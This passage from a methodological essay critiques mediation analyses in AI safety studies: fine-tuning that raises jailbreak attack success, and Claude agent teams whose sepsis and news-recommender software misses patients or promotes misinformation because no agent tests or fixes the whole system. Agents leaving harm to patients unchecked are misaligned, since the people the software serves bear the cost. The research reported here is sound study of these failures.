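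Pandey and colleagues tested some features more directly by removing the 20% of examples with the highest or lowest values of a feature and fine-tuning the model again. Attack success fell by 5.56% for the cybersecurity data and by up to 14.89% for one of the harmful data sets. These percentages are consistent with 17 successes instead of 18, and 40 instead of 47, out of 80 test prompts. The tests measure the total effect of a feature and give no information about drift.

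### A version that could answer the question

In a stronger version of this study, the researchers would control the treatment. They could write two versions of a data set that differ only in whether the wording is toxic. They would then fine-tune on each version with many random seeds, and repeat this for several data sets. Fraser and colleagues argue that reliable safety estimates for fine-tuned models need several rounds of fine-tuning.

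Drift is a property of a training run, so the sample size would be the number of runs. A doubly robust estimate would need at least dozens of runs to fit the outcome model and the classifier, with whole data sets held out for cross-fitting.

An experiment that manipulates the mediator M would need a mediator other than drift. Researchers cannot set drift to 0.005 without also choosing its direction. A model could drift that far by learning German or by learning to help with crimes, and the two would affect attack success very differently. Researchers could instead copy a particular activation from the model trained on clean wording into the one trained on toxic wording, or block a particular internal feature during fine-tuning.

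### Teams of agents and a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan and colleagues had AI agents write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. The test data had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment, that averages $1,080 per patient, so no software could meet both goals. The safety score was the share of the 28 sepsis cases that the software caught.

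In the baseline, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The researchers compared this team with a single agent and with four changes to the team:

- a group chat
- a safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could edit any file
- a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work
- the lead and the document together

They suspected diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent leaves the safety of the whole system to the others. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, discovered harm to patients and attempted a fix. The mediation analysis, which adds these three behaviours to the regression, covered 1,054 runs with five Claude models:

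| Configuration | Gain over baseline | Gain after adjustment | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 | 20.2 (10.8 to 29.5) | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 (1.5 to 19.0) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 20.0 (10.8 to 30.8) | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 0.9 (−6.0 to 6.9) | 6% |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 19.8 (11.4 to 30.4) | 62% |

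This is much better evidence than six averages. The researchers assigned configurations at random, so the gains in the first column are causal. They grouped runs into 30 clusters, one for each combination of model and configuration, which makes the intervals reflect differences between models. But each configuration has only five clusters, one per model, so the intervals may be too narrow.

The safety document is a useful comparison because it improved the score without making agents test or discover harm more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious in their own parts of the work. Its 6% share shows that the method doesn't attribute every improvement to diffusion of responsibility. But this comparison can't reveal confounding because the document barely changed M, and the same limitation applies to the number of completed problems in the tutor trial.

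Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, that the total effects are causal but the share attributed to testing, discovery and fixing is not, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them.

### What could bias the 84%

The regression coefficients may reflect confounding. With the other variables held fixed, scores were 9.6 points higher in runs where an agent tested the system, 35.8 points higher in runs with an attempted fix, and 17.6 points lower in runs where an agent discovered harm. The lower scores probably arise because agents discover harm when an early version of the software is bad, and a bad early version also tends to end with a lower score. Discovering a problem is very unlikely to make the software worse.

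The quality of the first version also affects the record of fixes, since the judge could record a fix only after an agent had discovered harm. If the first version already catches 27 of the 28 cases, the run will probably have no attempted fix and an excellent score, which makes fixing look less valuable than it is. Diligence would have the opposite effect, because careful agents may both test more and write better code. The 84% could therefore be too high or too low.

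Both confounders may depend on the treatment. A single agent sees the whole system, which could improve its first version as well as its testing. *MediPFN* (2026), which develops a new mediation estimator, explicitly assumes that there are no such confounders.

The three behaviours also confound each other. As *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains, an earlier mediator acts as a treatment-induced confounder for a later one. The 84% avoids this problem because it covers testing, discovery and fixing together. Dividing it among them is riskier because the split depends on the order in which they enter the regression. The single agent's advantage falls from 24.1 to 18.4 points when testing enters, to 16.8 with discovery and to 3.9 with fixing. In that order, fixing accounts for almost two thirds of the indirect effect.

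The regression also has no interaction terms, so it estimates a single effect of an attempted fix for all configurations. A uniform effect is doubtful, because a "fix" could be an edit to the code or just a message asking another agent to act. If fixes work better for a single agent than in a team, the reported figure may match neither the NIE nor the PIE, as with the Baron–Kenny regression in the refusal example.

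Outcome leakage is another risk, because the judge model was given each run's final score before it read the transcripts. Srinivasan and colleagues sensibly required the judge to support every positive label with a verbatim quotation and to mark zero when the evidence was unclear. But a judge told that the software missed 25 cases may still search harder for a sign that somebody noticed. Relabelling some transcripts with the score hidden would show whether this affects the labels.

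The analysis also excluded runs that timed out or failed. If some configurations fail more often than others, comparisons among the remaining runs are no longer fully random, and even the estimated total effects could be slightly wrong.

Neither study includes a sensitivity analysis, but the published figures for the sepsis task allow a rough one. The three behaviours explain about 19% of the variation in scores that model and configuration leave unexplained. If we treat their fitted combination as a single M, the indirect effect would vanish at an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. At ρ = 0.2, the single agent's share would fall from 84% to about 48%. So it seems likely that some of the effect runs through these behaviours, but the estimated share depends heavily on ρ.

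The pooled share also combines models with very different results. The single agent's advantage was 59.5 points with Mythos Preview, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 4.7 points with Opus 4.1 and 0.9 points with Sonnet 4.6. For the three models with the largest advantages, the share mediated was 79% for Mythos Preview, 118% for Opus 4.6 and 56% for Opus 4.7. With Opus 4.6, the 34.8-point advantage became a 6.4-point disadvantage after adjustment.

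### The recommender task

Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender. The safety score was the share of the recommender's 50 top-ranked articles that were not misinformation. The single agent again scored higher than the team, by 12.4 points, but the three behaviours accounted for only 2.0 points (16%) of the difference.

Across 1,079 runs, none of the five indirect effects was significant after correction for multiple tests. The effects for the single agent and for the lead and document together came closest, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.055. The safety lead's indirect effect was 111% of its total effect, but that total effect was only 1.5 points.

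The researchers argue that the indirect effects on this task really are small, and the data support them. The intervals are three to five times narrower than on the sepsis task, and agents in the baseline team discovered harm in only 7% of runs on average, compared with 27% for sepsis. The same method gave a share of 84% on one task and 16% on the other. This difference makes it less likely that the method automatically produces a high share, but it also means diffusion of responsibility can't be a general explanation for why teams are less safe.

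### Counting patterns or branching runs

A doubly robust version of the sepsis analysis would be fairly easy to build. Since a fix requires a discovery, the three behaviours can form at most six patterns, and the analyst could estimate how often each occurs without modelling a complicated distribution. The outcome model would use only the single-agent runs, so a fix could have a different value there than in a team.

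Overlap could be a problem. The cross-world mean describes a single agent that tests, discovers and fixes as rarely as the team does. If almost all of the 171 single-agent runs included a test, a few unusual runs would determine the estimate. Early quality would also still confound it. The researchers could score the first complete version in each run and use that score to estimate an interventional indirect effect, which permits measured confounders of this kind.

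An experiment would be more convincing. A researcher could pause each run when the first complete version exists, duplicate all the files and conversations, and give the agents in only one of the two copies an automatic test report showing which patients the software missed. Both copies would have the same early quality and equally diligent agents, so any difference in the final score would come from the report. Doing this for single agents and for teams would also show whether information about harm helps one more than the other.

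The study already contains a weaker form of this experiment. Some teams received a general instruction to test the system, while others received the exact command to run. Srinivasan and colleagues left the second group out of the mediation analysis. Comparing the two groups would show how the score changes when an instruction changes the amount of testing, although a more forceful instruction might also make agents more careful in other ways.

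### Doubly robust estimates for safety training

No published study appears to have used a doubly robust estimator to measure how much of the effect of safety training ran through an intermediate measure. In the nearest work, Cao uses such an estimator for mediation, but on simulated patients. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies double robustness to aligning a model, not to dividing up the effect of past training. Guo and colleagues, and Loos and Eberle, measured indirect effects of training in patching experiments, but they set the model's internal state directly, and the training they studied either damaged safeguards or taught other behaviour.

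Researchers already have estimators they could apply to open models with published checkpoints. *Quadruply robust methods for causal mediation analysis* (2026), for example, adds a further correction to the standard doubly robust approach. It would be harder to find a mediator M that means the same thing at both checkpoints and has no hidden common cause with the outcome Y.
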